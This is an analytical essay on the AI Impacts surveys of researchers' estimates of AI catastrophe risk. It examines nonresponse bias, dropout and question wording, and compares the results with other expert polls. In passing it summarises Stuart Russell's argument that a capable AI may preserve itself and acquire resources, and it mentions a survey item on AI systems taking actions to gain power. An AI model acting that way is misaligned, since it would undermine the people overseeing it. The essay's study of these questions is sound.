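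The published shares confirm her result for the impact question. About 1,563 of the 2,704 people who answered it gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. For the median to fall below 5%, more than 420 missing people would have had to answer below 5%, but only 74 people who started the survey left this question unanswered.

The 10% median on the loss-of-control version is less secure. About 340 of the 661 answers were at 10% or above. If 5% of the people due to receive this version had left before answering, and all of them would have answered below 10%, counting them would lower the share from 51% to 49% and bring the median below 10%. That two-point change hardly matters to anyone's view of the field, but it would make it false to say that half of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%.

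### Why the reply is weaker for 2022

Grace answers the objection about respondents dropping out with figures from the 2023 survey, but the "half of AI researchers" claim came from the 2022 survey, which 27% of respondents left before the end. If all the dropouts who were due to receive the loss-of-control version of the extinction question would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or above would have been about 36% instead of half.

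The 2022 survey has no answer to the impact question from 179 of its 738 respondents. In the worst case, where all 179 would have given low answers, the true median would be near the 34th percentile of the published answers. A quarter of the people who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, so even if all 179 had done the same, only 43% of respondents would be at 0% and the median would still be above it. But the median could well fall below 5%. In 2023, 42% of answers were below 5%, and a similar spread in 2022 would put the 34th percentile below 5% too.

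This worst case is unlikely, because it requires everyone who left to be less worried than the typical person who stayed. People also leave surveys because they are bored or interrupted. Still, the pattern of answers is consistent with some bias. In 2022, the surveyors collected 663 usable answers about when HLMI or the full automation of work would arrive, about 100 more than they got to the impact question. This suggests that some people stopped, or skipped a question, around the point where the survey turned from dates to consequences. Either fatigue or dislike of the impact question could explain that.

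Some critics suspect that respondents quit the surveys in protest at the attention to existential risk. Grace replies that half of the respondents in 2023 rated everyday dangers before they reached the extinction questions. But the team only added those ratings that year, so they can't have kept anyone from quitting the 2022 survey.

Comparing the two waves gives better evidence. If the people who dropped out in 2022 had been mostly unconcerned, the answers to the extinction questions should have fallen in 2023, when nearly everyone stayed, unless researchers had become more worried in the meantime. The mean rose slightly on the general version, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and fell slightly on the loss-of-control version, from 20.5% to 19.4%. Both medians stayed the same. On the impact question, however, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance did fall, from 48% to 38%, which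 could mean that drop-out had inflated the 2022 figure or that researchers had become less worried.

Even for 2023, Grace's worst-case argument covers only people who answered at least one question. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them, plus the 74 who started but never answered the impact question, would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving it at least 5% would fall from 58% to 48%, and the median would drop below 5%. That assumption is extreme, since only 42% of those who answered the question were below 5%. Grace adds that people could view only three pages of questions before having to answer one, and only the third page mentioned human extinction, so many of the 492 probably never saw it. About 15,000 more people with working addresses never opened the survey.

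## Whether researchers who did not respond think differently

In 2023, 15,681 of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses answered no questions, and 97% of them never opened the survey. If these nonrespondents worry less about AI than the 2,778 people who responded, the published figures exaggerate the field's concern.

### Low response rates in other surveys

Lilly, who challenged the 2023 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a response rate below about 70% generally raises concerns about bias, and noted that JAMA, a leading medical journal, asks for more than 60%. The survey's response rate was 15%, far below both figures.

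In *Issues Facing the Field*, the survey methodologists Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008) call non-response rates "poor indicators" of the error that non-response causes. A survey's overall response rate can't show how biased each result is, because the bias varies from question to question. If women reply less often than men, a survey will underestimate the share of women in the field, but it can still be accurate on questions that men and women answer alike.

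If *y* is a person's answer and *ρ* is the probability that this person responds, the bias in the survey's average is the covariance of *y* and *ρ* divided by the average of *ρ*. The covariance is positive if people with high answers are more likely to respond, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if the two are unrelated. *Against All Odds*, a paper on how well random samples withstand falling response rates, points out that a low response rate adds no bias when the covariance is zero.

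The same gap in response rates between two groups causes a larger error when few people reply, because the formula for the error divides by the average response rate. Suppose exactly half of all researchers are concerned about a catastrophe. If 17.3% of the concerned researchers and 12.7% of the others respond, the overall response rate is 15% and nearly 58% of respondents are concerned, an error of almost 8 percentage points. If the rates are instead 72.3% and 67.7%, the gap is still 4.6 points, but the overall rate is 70% and the error is less than 2 points.

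Studies of real surveys disagree about whether lower response rates mean more bias. *Against All Odds* cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, by Groves in 2006 and by Groves and Peytcheva in 2008. Both found that the response rate was a poor guide to the amount of bias. But Cornesse and Bosnjak pooled 69 papers in 2018 and found that surveys with lower response rates tended to be more biased.

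Grace and colleagues defend their response rate as typical of large expert surveys. They cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys and lower rates for longer mailing lists. His analysis predicts about 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people, like theirs, so the 2023 survey's rate was higher than expected.

This is weak support. Hamilton's analysis is a company white paper, written as guidance for industry more than twenty years ago. Lilly also doubted that other large surveys pay their participants nearly as well, which makes the 15% response rate less impressive. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is a closer match because they recruited AI researchers in a similar way, and only 4% of those they contacted responded.

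These comparisons can only show that a 15% response rate is normal. If people who worry about AI are more eager to answer surveys about it, every such survey could have a normal response rate and the same bias.

### What the invitation revealed

Very few non-respondents opened the survey, so nearly all of them, if they made a decision at all, based it on the e-mails. Their views on extinction could affect that decision only if something in the e-mails made them think of the subject. *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (National Academies, 2013) lists the importance of a topic to the recipient among the influences on whether people take part, so it matters that the invitation was vague.

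The links to earlier surveys revealed a little more. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 e-mails linked to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which covers only dates for AI milestones, and to a web page on the 2022 survey, which mentions extinction, but not near the top. A curious recipient could have found that mention within a few minutes, but it seems very unlikely that thousands did.

Some people may also have recognised the surveyors. In the 2024 survey, four respondents mentioned Grace by name in written comments, and two said they were familiar with her. The 2016 survey is a better test of whether the organisation's reputation drew in worried researchers, because Grace ran it when AI Impacts was, in her words, "extremely non-famous". Its response rate was higher than in 2023, and its median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same, 5%. If reputation had this effect, the median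 should have been lower in 2016, unless the rest of the field was more worried then.

Even a vague invitation can select people by opinion. An e-mail about the future of AI progress is more interesting to someone who expects AI to change the world than to someone who thinks the subject is hype. People who expect such change may give higher probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so this selection would inflate both estimates even if nobody responded out of a particular concern about extinction.

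The $50 payment should reduce any skew toward people interested in the topic, because it gives indifferent people a reason to reply. Christiano made this point on the forum and added that the payment might also bring in more academics and junior staff. But the 2023 pilot, like the 2022 trial of logos, measured only the number of replies, not the mix of opinions. Grace told lilly that offering $100 the year before had "if anything" lowered the response rate.

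Grace also argues in her FAQ that if many researchers had avoided the 2023 survey because they expected questions about extinction, others should have quit when they reached those questions, yet few people left the survey once they had started. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects to be paid $50 has a good reason to put up with a question that would have kept them away at the start.

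Some researchers decline to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link where they could quickly explain why they did not want to participate, and only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent such research from increasing advocacy for slowing AI down or drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents share such motives, and says the effect on the results would be small even if they did.

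Of the respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 10% of non-respondents stayed away in protest and would all have answered below 5%, while the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share among everyone invited is about 53%. If protesters are as common as in Grace's poll, 2 in 12, it is just under 50%. Twelve people are far too few to show which figure is closer. The effect is small in percentage points, as Grace says, but it could be enough to remove the majority.

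### Who replied

The team used public information to make its best guess at the gender, region, number of citations, PhD start year and type of employer of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, both chosen at random. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Grace and colleagues say in the abstract of the journal paper that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates these differences.

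Differences in response rates between groups distort a survey's result only if the groups also hold different opinions, and here those differences of opinion are mostly small. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 57.8% among all respondents.

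Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, so their underrepresentation among respondents probably raised the figures a little. Only about one in ten of the researchers in these samples was a woman. Even if the share of women answering 5% or more were 20 points lower than the share of men, representing women proportionally would reduce the overall share by only about half a point. More replies from Asia would tend to raise the estimates, because respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in Europe and North America.

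Respondents' answers varied more with time in the field than with citations. An extremely bad outcome was given at least a 5% chance by 51.4% of respondents with at least 10 years in their current field and 48.0% of those with at least 20. If experienced researchers were much less likely to reply than newcomers, the majority giving at least a 5% chance would be smaller among all researchers than among respondents. Grace and colleagues compared the two samples on the year people began their PhDs and list no notable difference.

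These comparisons cover only demographics. A correction based on them assumes that a young academic in Europe who ignored the e-mails thinks like one who answered them. The beekeepers' association could find that members who replied were similar in age and number of hives to those who didn't, and still overestimate winter losses because members who had lost a colony were more likely to reply.

### How lopsided the replies would have to be

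One way to assess nonresponse bias is to calculate how much more likely concerned researchers would have to be to respond than others before a given conclusion fails. Here, a concerned researcher is one who gives an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Let *t* be the true share of concerned researchers, *p* their share among respondents, and *r* how many times as likely they are to respond as other researchers.

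If the other researchers respond at a rate *q*, the concerned ones respond at the rate *rq*. Replies from concerned researchers are then in proportion to *trq*, and replies from the others to (1 − *t*)*q*. The *q* cancels out, so that *p* = *tr*/(*tr* + 1 − *t*). Solving for the true share gives

*t* = *p*/(*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to three results from 2023. In each column, respondents count as concerned if they gave at least the probability in the heading.

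| How many times as likely concerned researchers are to respond | True share at 5% or more, impact question | True share at 10% or more, impact question | True share at 10% or more, loss-of-control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (less likely than the others) | 67% | 48% | 61% |
| 1 (no selection, as published) | 58% | 38% | 51% |
| 1.37 | 50% | 31% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% | 41% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% | 35% |
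| 3 | 31% | 17% | 26% |

If concerned researchers were more than 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others (*r* > 1.37), the majority giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would disappear, and the median on the impact question would fall below 5%. That is a small difference, equivalent to 17.3% of concerned researchers replying and 12.7% of the others. On the loss-of-control version, the majority disappears at an *r* of about 1.06. But even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, 31% of the field would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Modest selection could therefore overturn the claim that most researchers are concerned, but only very strong selection could make them a small minority.

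Christiano did a rougher version of this calculation in his exchange with lilly. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. He estimated that if people with this view were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be about 20%. He agreed that this would be a significant revision, but thought it no larger than other errors in the survey.

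He also found a threefold difference implausible. The e-mails did not mention risk, and he would have been surprised if an opinion so loosely connected with the decision to reply had even a twofold effect. He said that would imply a serious "piranha problem", the statisticians' term for the difficulty that many separate influences can't all have large effects on the same outcome. If one loosely related opinion could double the response rate, dozens of other traits should be able to do the same, and their effects would interfere with one another. The biggest demographic differences were around 1.5 to 1, which he took as a reasonable guess for opinions too. On that guess, the published 40% could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

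Lilly had no direct reply to this and never put a number on the suspected bias. But Christiano's guess is worse for the surveyors than his tone suggests. He applied it to the people who gave 10% or more, who were a minority anyway. Applied to the 57.8% who gave at least 5%, the same factor of 1.5 gives a true share between 48% and 67%, which may not be a majority. The guess also rests on an analogy with demographics, and people's opinions about AI could easily affect whether they answer a survey about AI more than their employer does.

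Without any assumption about *r*, the bounds on the true share of concerned researchers are very wide. At a response rate of 15%, the concerned respondents make up 8.7% of everyone contacted. The true share is therefore about 9% if no non-respondent is concerned and about 94% if all of them are. Neither extreme is believable. The lower one would require every concerned researcher contacted to have replied, about 14 times the response rate of the others.

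The 60% response rate that lilly wanted would not have settled the matter either. With the same proportions of answers, the bounds would have been 35% and 75%. To establish a majority without assuming anything about nonrespondents, the team would have needed replies from about 87% of the people it contacted.

### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

Grace has a more direct argument that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. The 2023 survey asked people how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace found that the median answer on the extinction questions was also 5% among those who chose "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"). She argues that someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a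 survey because of it, and is also unlikely to know the surveyors or their earlier work.

The 5% median does not drop when Grace leaves out people from the AI safety community, who work on these risks professionally and sometimes wrote to the team to make sure that their colleagues had been invited. This is fairly strong evidence that the median does not depend on them. A cruder check gives the same result for the majority who, on the impact question, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if all of the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject were in that majority, about 53% of the remaining respondents were too.

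The argument doesn't rule out selection among people who have thought little about the subject. Such a person can still have a vague feeling that AI is dangerous, or that such talk is silly, and the feeling may affect whether an e-mail about the future of AI seems worth opening. Suppose that, of 1,000 such researchers, 400 would answer 5% or more and 600 would answer less. If 20% of the first group and 12% of the second reply, the survey gets 80 responses from the first and 72 from the second. The median response is then at least 5%, although the median for all 1,000 is lower. The argument also doesn't account for sceptics who have thought a great deal about the subject and decline for that reason, because leaving out the enthusiasts' answers does not add the missing sceptics' answers.

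One table in the journal paper appears to show that people who had thought more were much more likely to be concerned, but its figures contradict the rest of the paper. In the table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Yet the paper also reports a median of 5% for the people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%.

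The totals don't fit either. Those percentages amount to about 1,000 people, while in the whole survey only about 1,020 gave 10% or more. Almost nobody among the 900 or so respondents with a "moderate" amount of thought could then have done so. Grace and colleagues printed the same figures in the preprint, so this is not a slip made in preparing the journal version. (Swapping the column headings would fix the table's figures for extremely good outcomes, but not those for extremely bad ones.)

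The medians are the safer evidence. On the impact question, the median was 5% both for people who had thought more about the subject and for those who had thought less. On the extinction questions, it was 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for the others. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more, and either could explain this mild difference.

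### An audience that chose the topic

A study from Harvard shows how strongly people can self-select when they know exactly what they are choosing. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous polls before and after the event, mainly for the 89 people whose answers could be matched.

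Before Soares spoke, the median answer for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was about 50%. The AI researchers who answered the corresponding question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Self-selection can't account for the whole gap. Kestin and Soares adapted the question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they offered seven ranges instead of a blank for a number. Only 9% of the audience were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject. The polls were also taken two and a half years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time.

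Another item in the poll allows a more direct comparison because other pollsters had used exactly the same wording. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. If the people who might have come held the same views as American voters, those who agreed were nearly six times as likely to end up in the sample as those who didn't. If they held the same views as the undergraduates, those who agreed were about 20 times as likely. Neither group is a close match, and opinions may have changed since, so these figures only illustrate the possible size of the effect.

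The vague, paid invitation from AI Impacts should produce far weaker selection than a talk with that title. But the Harvard results are also relevant to Grace's argument about people who had thought little. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much their audience had previously heard about the dangers of AI and their estimates of the risk before the talk. However, even the 16 of the 89 who had heard little or nothing about the arguments had chosen to spend an evening hearing them.

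Newcomers in this clearly self-selected sample were about as worried as everyone else, which is much the same pattern that Grace offers as evidence against self-selection. Sixteen people is a small number, and having heard the arguments is not quite the same as having thought about the subject. But the result still casts doubt on her premise that people without much background in a topic don't choose to take part in a survey because of that topic.

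### Following up the people who did not reply

Surveying a small random sample of the 15,681 non-respondents would measure the bias directly, provided that most of the people in the sample answered.

The surveyors would first draw perhaps 400 names at random from the list of non-respondents. They would then try much harder to reach these 400 than they could for the whole list, using a much larger payment, phone calls, a personal message from someone the researcher knows, or a conversation at a conference. Money alone may not be enough, given Grace's experience with $100. A questionnaire of two or three minutes would help, since it needs only the question whose bias the team wants to measure. The invitation would have to stay as vague as before. Finally, the surveyors would combine the two sets of answers, weighting the original respondents at 15% and the follow-up sample at 85% to match the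 share of the field each represents.

If 300 of the 400 answer and 45% of them give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the estimate for everyone contacted is 0.15 × 57.8 + 0.85 × 45, or about 47%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The estimate falls to 37% if none of the 100 people who still refuse would give a chance that high, and rises to 59% if all of them would. Without the follow-up, the bounds are 9% and 94%. Paying each of the 300 respondents $300 would cost $90,000, a little less than the roughly $100,000 that Grace mentions for the main survey.

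A survey team that follows up nonrespondents to measure bias must choose them at random. *Science and survey management* discusses the National Survey of Family Growth, an American survey that had a final phase for people who had not yet answered. In one cycle, the organisers favoured areas with many such people and cases that seemed more likely to respond. That tends to produce more interviews for the money, but a team measuring bias most needs answers from the reluctant people, and would learn little from those who were about to reply anyway.

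Lilly proposed instead inviting only about 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. Another commenter objected that this would cost $400,000, but lilly pointed out that not everyone would reply. At a 30% response rate, the payments would total $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 that lilly estimated was paid in 2023. Christiano agreed that a smaller group and a higher payment would be a good way to measure the effects of non-response. But at that rate 70% of the group would still not respond, whereas a follow-up sample concentrates the money on the people whose opinions are missing.

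A very short questionnaire may get different answers from the main survey even when people's opinions are the same. In the main survey, people estimate when machines will master various tasks before they reach the impact question, and those earlier questions may influence their answers. To separate this effect from a real difference of opinion, the team could send the short version to some researchers in the next wave's ordinary mailing and compare their answers with those of people who took the full survey.

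## Whether the wording produces the answer

Even if the researchers who answered in 2023 represented the whole field, the wording of the questions could have raised their estimates. Critics object that the impact question tells people to assume HLMI will exist, that the extinction questions combine extinction with disempowerment, that no question explains how a catastrophe would happen, and that mentioning extinction leads people to think of it. AI Impacts has tested only a few of the features critics object to by giving different wordings to randomly assigned groups.

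### Assuming that HLMI will exist

If Dietterich is right that this assumption inflates the answers, people should give lower answers to questions that leave it out. The extinction questions leave it out, but the answers to them were higher. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more on the impact question, compared with 41% to 51% on the extinction questions. Nearly all respondents answered the impact question and one extinction question, so the answers come from almost the same people.

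In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that the finding is robust because all four questions gave similar medians. That counts against Dietterich's explanation, but the questions also differ in other ways. "Future AI advances" includes systems that fall short of HLMI. The extinction questions also have a single blank to fill in, while on the impact question respondents must take every point they give to catastrophe from one of four other outcomes. Either difference could have raised the answers enough to outweigh any drop from no longer assuming that HLMI will exist. A clean test would give half of the respondents the current impact question and the other half a version with a sixth outcome, "HLMI will never exist".

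The assumption can substantially inflate answers only among people who seriously doubt that HLMI is possible. The definition of HLMI may matter more. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to researchers from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts warns against direct comparison because Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The rewording is a more likely cause than a change of opinion, since estimates would have had to fall by 2019 and rise again by 2022.

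### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts added the extinction questions in 2022 because the earlier wording, "extremely bad", seemed ambiguous in retrospect, as Grace (2022) explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The median answers to the new questions were 5% and 10%, and she concluded from them that respondents had not been using "extremely bad" for outcomes that were merely disastrous. Grace and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the 2023 answers, but more tentatively.

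The new questions are also ambiguous, since respondents had to decide how bad a loss of power must be to count as "similarly permanent and severe". Grace says she added disempowerment to cover every outcome that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive. She argues that for many purposes the difference doesn't matter, but she accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially if "extinction" makes people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

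Her own 2022 post shows how easily this happens. She called the outcome "x-risk" (short for existential risk) when she reported the loss-of-control version and "human extinction" when she reported the general one, although both versions word the outcome identically. The first commenter had assumed that x-risk was the broader category, and so hadn't found its higher median odd.

The survey data can't show how much of the 5% estimate reflects extinction alone. The nearest evidence is a 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which AI experts estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. AI Impacts' 100-year question, which includes disempowerment, had a median of 5%. The interval is too wide to tell whether leaving out disempowerment makes a difference.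 AI Impacts could test this by giving a random group of respondents a version of the question that doesn't mention disempowerment.

### No mechanism and no stated capabilities

Van Erven's complaint that the questions don't specify what the AI can do fits the extinction questions, which mention only "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems". It fits the impact question less well, because the definition of HLMI sets out what the machines can do. His complaint that the questions don't specify a mechanism applies to all of them. AI Impacts opened the 2022 questionnaire by acknowledging that many questions involved a lot of uncertainty and asking for people's "current best guesses". It also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. Such testing can show whether people understand the words, but it doesn't give them all the same scenario to judge.

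If vague wording inflates the estimates, a more specific question should produce lower ones. The three extinction questions allow a partial test, because each went to a random group of respondents.

| Version in 2023 | What it adds to the general version | Answers | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | 1,321 | 47% |
| 100-year | a deadline | 655 | 41% |
| Loss-of-control | a cause | 661 | 51% |

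Adding a deadline lowered the share by 6 points, more than the margin of error of about 4.6 points on that gap. Consistent answers would show a drop, since a catastrophe within 100 years is less likely than one at any time. Adding a cause, if it had any effect, raised the estimates. In both 2022 and 2023, the loss-of-control version had the higher median, 10% against 5%, although it covers only one route to the outcome.

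The differing medians don't show that any respondent was inconsistent, because nobody answered both versions. Grace pointed out in 2022 that the median was very near the divide between 5% and 10%. Suppose every researcher would give the same answer to both versions, with exactly half answering 10% or more and many others answering 5%. In a random group, the share answering 10% or more is then equally likely to be just above or just below half, so the group's median is equally likely to be 10% or 5%. There is a one in four chance that the loss-of-control group's median is 10% and the general group's is 5%.

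In 2022, AI Impacts suggested noise of this kind as an explanation. That became less plausible in 2023, when the pattern appeared again in a much larger sample. The 4-point gap in the table is within its margin of error of 4.7 points. But the mean answer was 3.2 points higher on the loss-of-control version, and the margin of error on that gap is only about 2.3 points if answers were about as spread out as in 2022.

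AI Impacts' other suggested explanation is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture. One beekeeper might put the chance that a colony will die this winter at 15%, while another who is asked for the chance that mites will kill it might say 20%, because the word "mites" brings a convincing story to mind. Loss of control is the best-known story about dangerous AI, and mentioning it could raise estimates in the same way.

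If so, naming a mechanism might have produced even more alarming headlines, contrary to van Erven's objection. A question that breaks the catastrophe into steps could lower the estimates, since someone who gives each of five necessary steps a 60% chance, given the steps before it, is committed to an overall chance of about 8%. AI Impacts has not asked for estimates in that form.

The survey describes one mechanism in detail but doesn't ask for its probability. Some respondents read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He argues that a highly capable system may pursue an objective that leaves out something people value, and that it will try to preserve itself and acquire resources to succeed. In 2023, 54% of those who rated the argument said that it points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They were responding to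 a specific argument, not only to a vague phrase. But respondents can consider a problem important without thinking it is likely to cause a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked whether some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median below "even chance".

### Whether naming extinction suggests it

Dietterich told Scientific American that questions framed in this way promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Grace answered that half of the respondents in 2023 rated everyday dangers before the questions about extinction. That answer is incomplete, because some of the eleven scenarios they rated were catastrophes, such as dangerous groups using AI to engineer viruses, or a powerful AI system causing disaster because its goals are wrong. People who had just rated these scenarios were already thinking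 about disasters.

The software chose at random which half of the respondents rated the scenarios first, so anyone with the published answers can check whether doing so changed the answers to the impact question. That comparison would measure the effect of the list of scenarios, not of the word "extinction". Every respondent saw "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome, and the extinction questions came near the end. The survey therefore has no group that estimated the chance of catastrophe without having read the word.

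Leaving out the example of extinction would not necessarily lower the answers. A respondent who considers mass unemployment or a surveillance state extremely bad may count it as "on balance bad" after seeing the example. Without the example, that respondent would assign more probability to the worst category.

AI Impacts ran one experiment on the examples in a question. Before asking how much society should prioritise AI safety research, the team gave four examples of such research, including work on long-term existential risks. In 2023, a random half of the respondents also read a fifth example, about bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found almost no difference between the two halves' answers (0.03 standard deviations, *p* = 0.56). With 1,329 answers, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. But both halves read the example about existential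 risks, so the experiment didn't test the effect of that example. A stronger test would be to remove the example of extinction from the impact question for half of the respondents, or to ask an open question that names no danger.

### How much wording changes the forecast dates

Wording has large effects elsewhere in the survey. In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, and the full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. The survey defines full automation in the same way as HLMI, but for occupations instead of tasks. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they were about 70 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

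Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates when asked about labour than when asked about HLMI. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the labour question, respondents estimated automation dates for four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

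The form of the answer mattered too, as it had in 2016. In 2023, respondents who gave numbers of years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. In 2022, according to Grace, the figures were 29 and 46 years. The gap was 17 years in both surveys, larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between them.

Grace and colleagues admit that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording shift the answers this much, even the combined answer to a single question is not an accurate guide. They add that wording could also affect the estimates of extinction risk, although they think researchers may be less susceptible because of their expertise and quantitative training.

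The steady medians on the questions about catastrophe are less reassuring than Grace suggests, because AI Impacts never varied those questions as much. In all four, respondents give a percentage. They never had to express the risk as odds, such as one in a thousand, or choose from a list of ranges, and they saw no examples of rare events before answering. The median changed little when the deadline or cause changed, but it might still change with the form of the answer, which moved the dates by a factor of two.

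### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Some researchers have tried to measure worry about AI by asking only about dates. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence send a one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, a title given for long records of important work in the field. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 2019).

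Etzioni counted any answer over 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5% of the answers fell into that category. *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September under a headline that said experts don't see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as unworried. They wrote that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify ignoring any catastrophic risk from climate change more than 25 years away. They added that the poll would equally have supported a headline that 75% of experts consider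 superintelligence inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell are right that a late date is compatible with a high risk. The option Russell chose was also extremely broad. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes another respondent who thought superintelligence was most likely centuries away, "but not never". But dates still matter to risk. The quarter who answered "never" can't consistently expect superintelligence to destroy humanity, and someone who expects it in 300 years should give a low estimate when asked about the risk in the next 100.

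Their own evidence has a similar weakness. They cite Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Those two categories together include outcomes well short of catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean answers for the same categories were 18% and 9%, so the milder one accounted for two-thirds of the combined probability.

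Etzioni responded in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three agreed on the need for data. He did not defend the inference that a distant date means there is no threat.

### Closed questions in other surveys

Two later surveys asked more directly about danger or about the outcome, but neither asked for a probability. In one of them, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers in 2022. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

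Only 36% of respondents to the survey by Michael's team agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war this century. Such a war would probably leave survivors, so this is a lower threshold than extinction, yet 58% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The wording may account for some of this difference. Michael's team asked only about this century and about decisions made by AI, which excludes people using AI as a weapon. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how likely something must be to count as plausible. If most of them chose a threshold around 10%, the result would be very close to the 38% who gave at least that chance on the AI Impacts question. Selection could also explain a good part of the difference, since only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target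 group, about 5%, took part in the survey by Michael's team.

The polling company Generation Lab surveyed computer science professors at leading American universities twice in 2023. According to its *AI Expert Survey*, the company builds its list of scholars from information from their universities and pays those who complete a survey. In the first poll, which ran from mid-July to early August, 213 professors answered a question about whether AI would escape human control. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reports that about one in five said it would "definitely" stay under control. The rest were split between those who said it would "probably not" get out of control and those who said it "probably" or "definitely" would.

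Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, concluded that a "human-crushing AI" does not concern most of the smartest people in the debate. His poll provides little support for this, since about four in five of the professors did not rule out a loss of control. It doesn't contradict him either, because an AI could escape control without being "human-crushing".

The second poll began on 25 October 2023, the day after AI Impacts closed its survey. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) reports that 72% of the 216 professors were optimistic about "where we will land with AI in the end". In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. The two samples gave much the same answer to roughly the same question. Nearly half of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey also reported a small chance of disaster, but the professors' poll gave them no way to do so.

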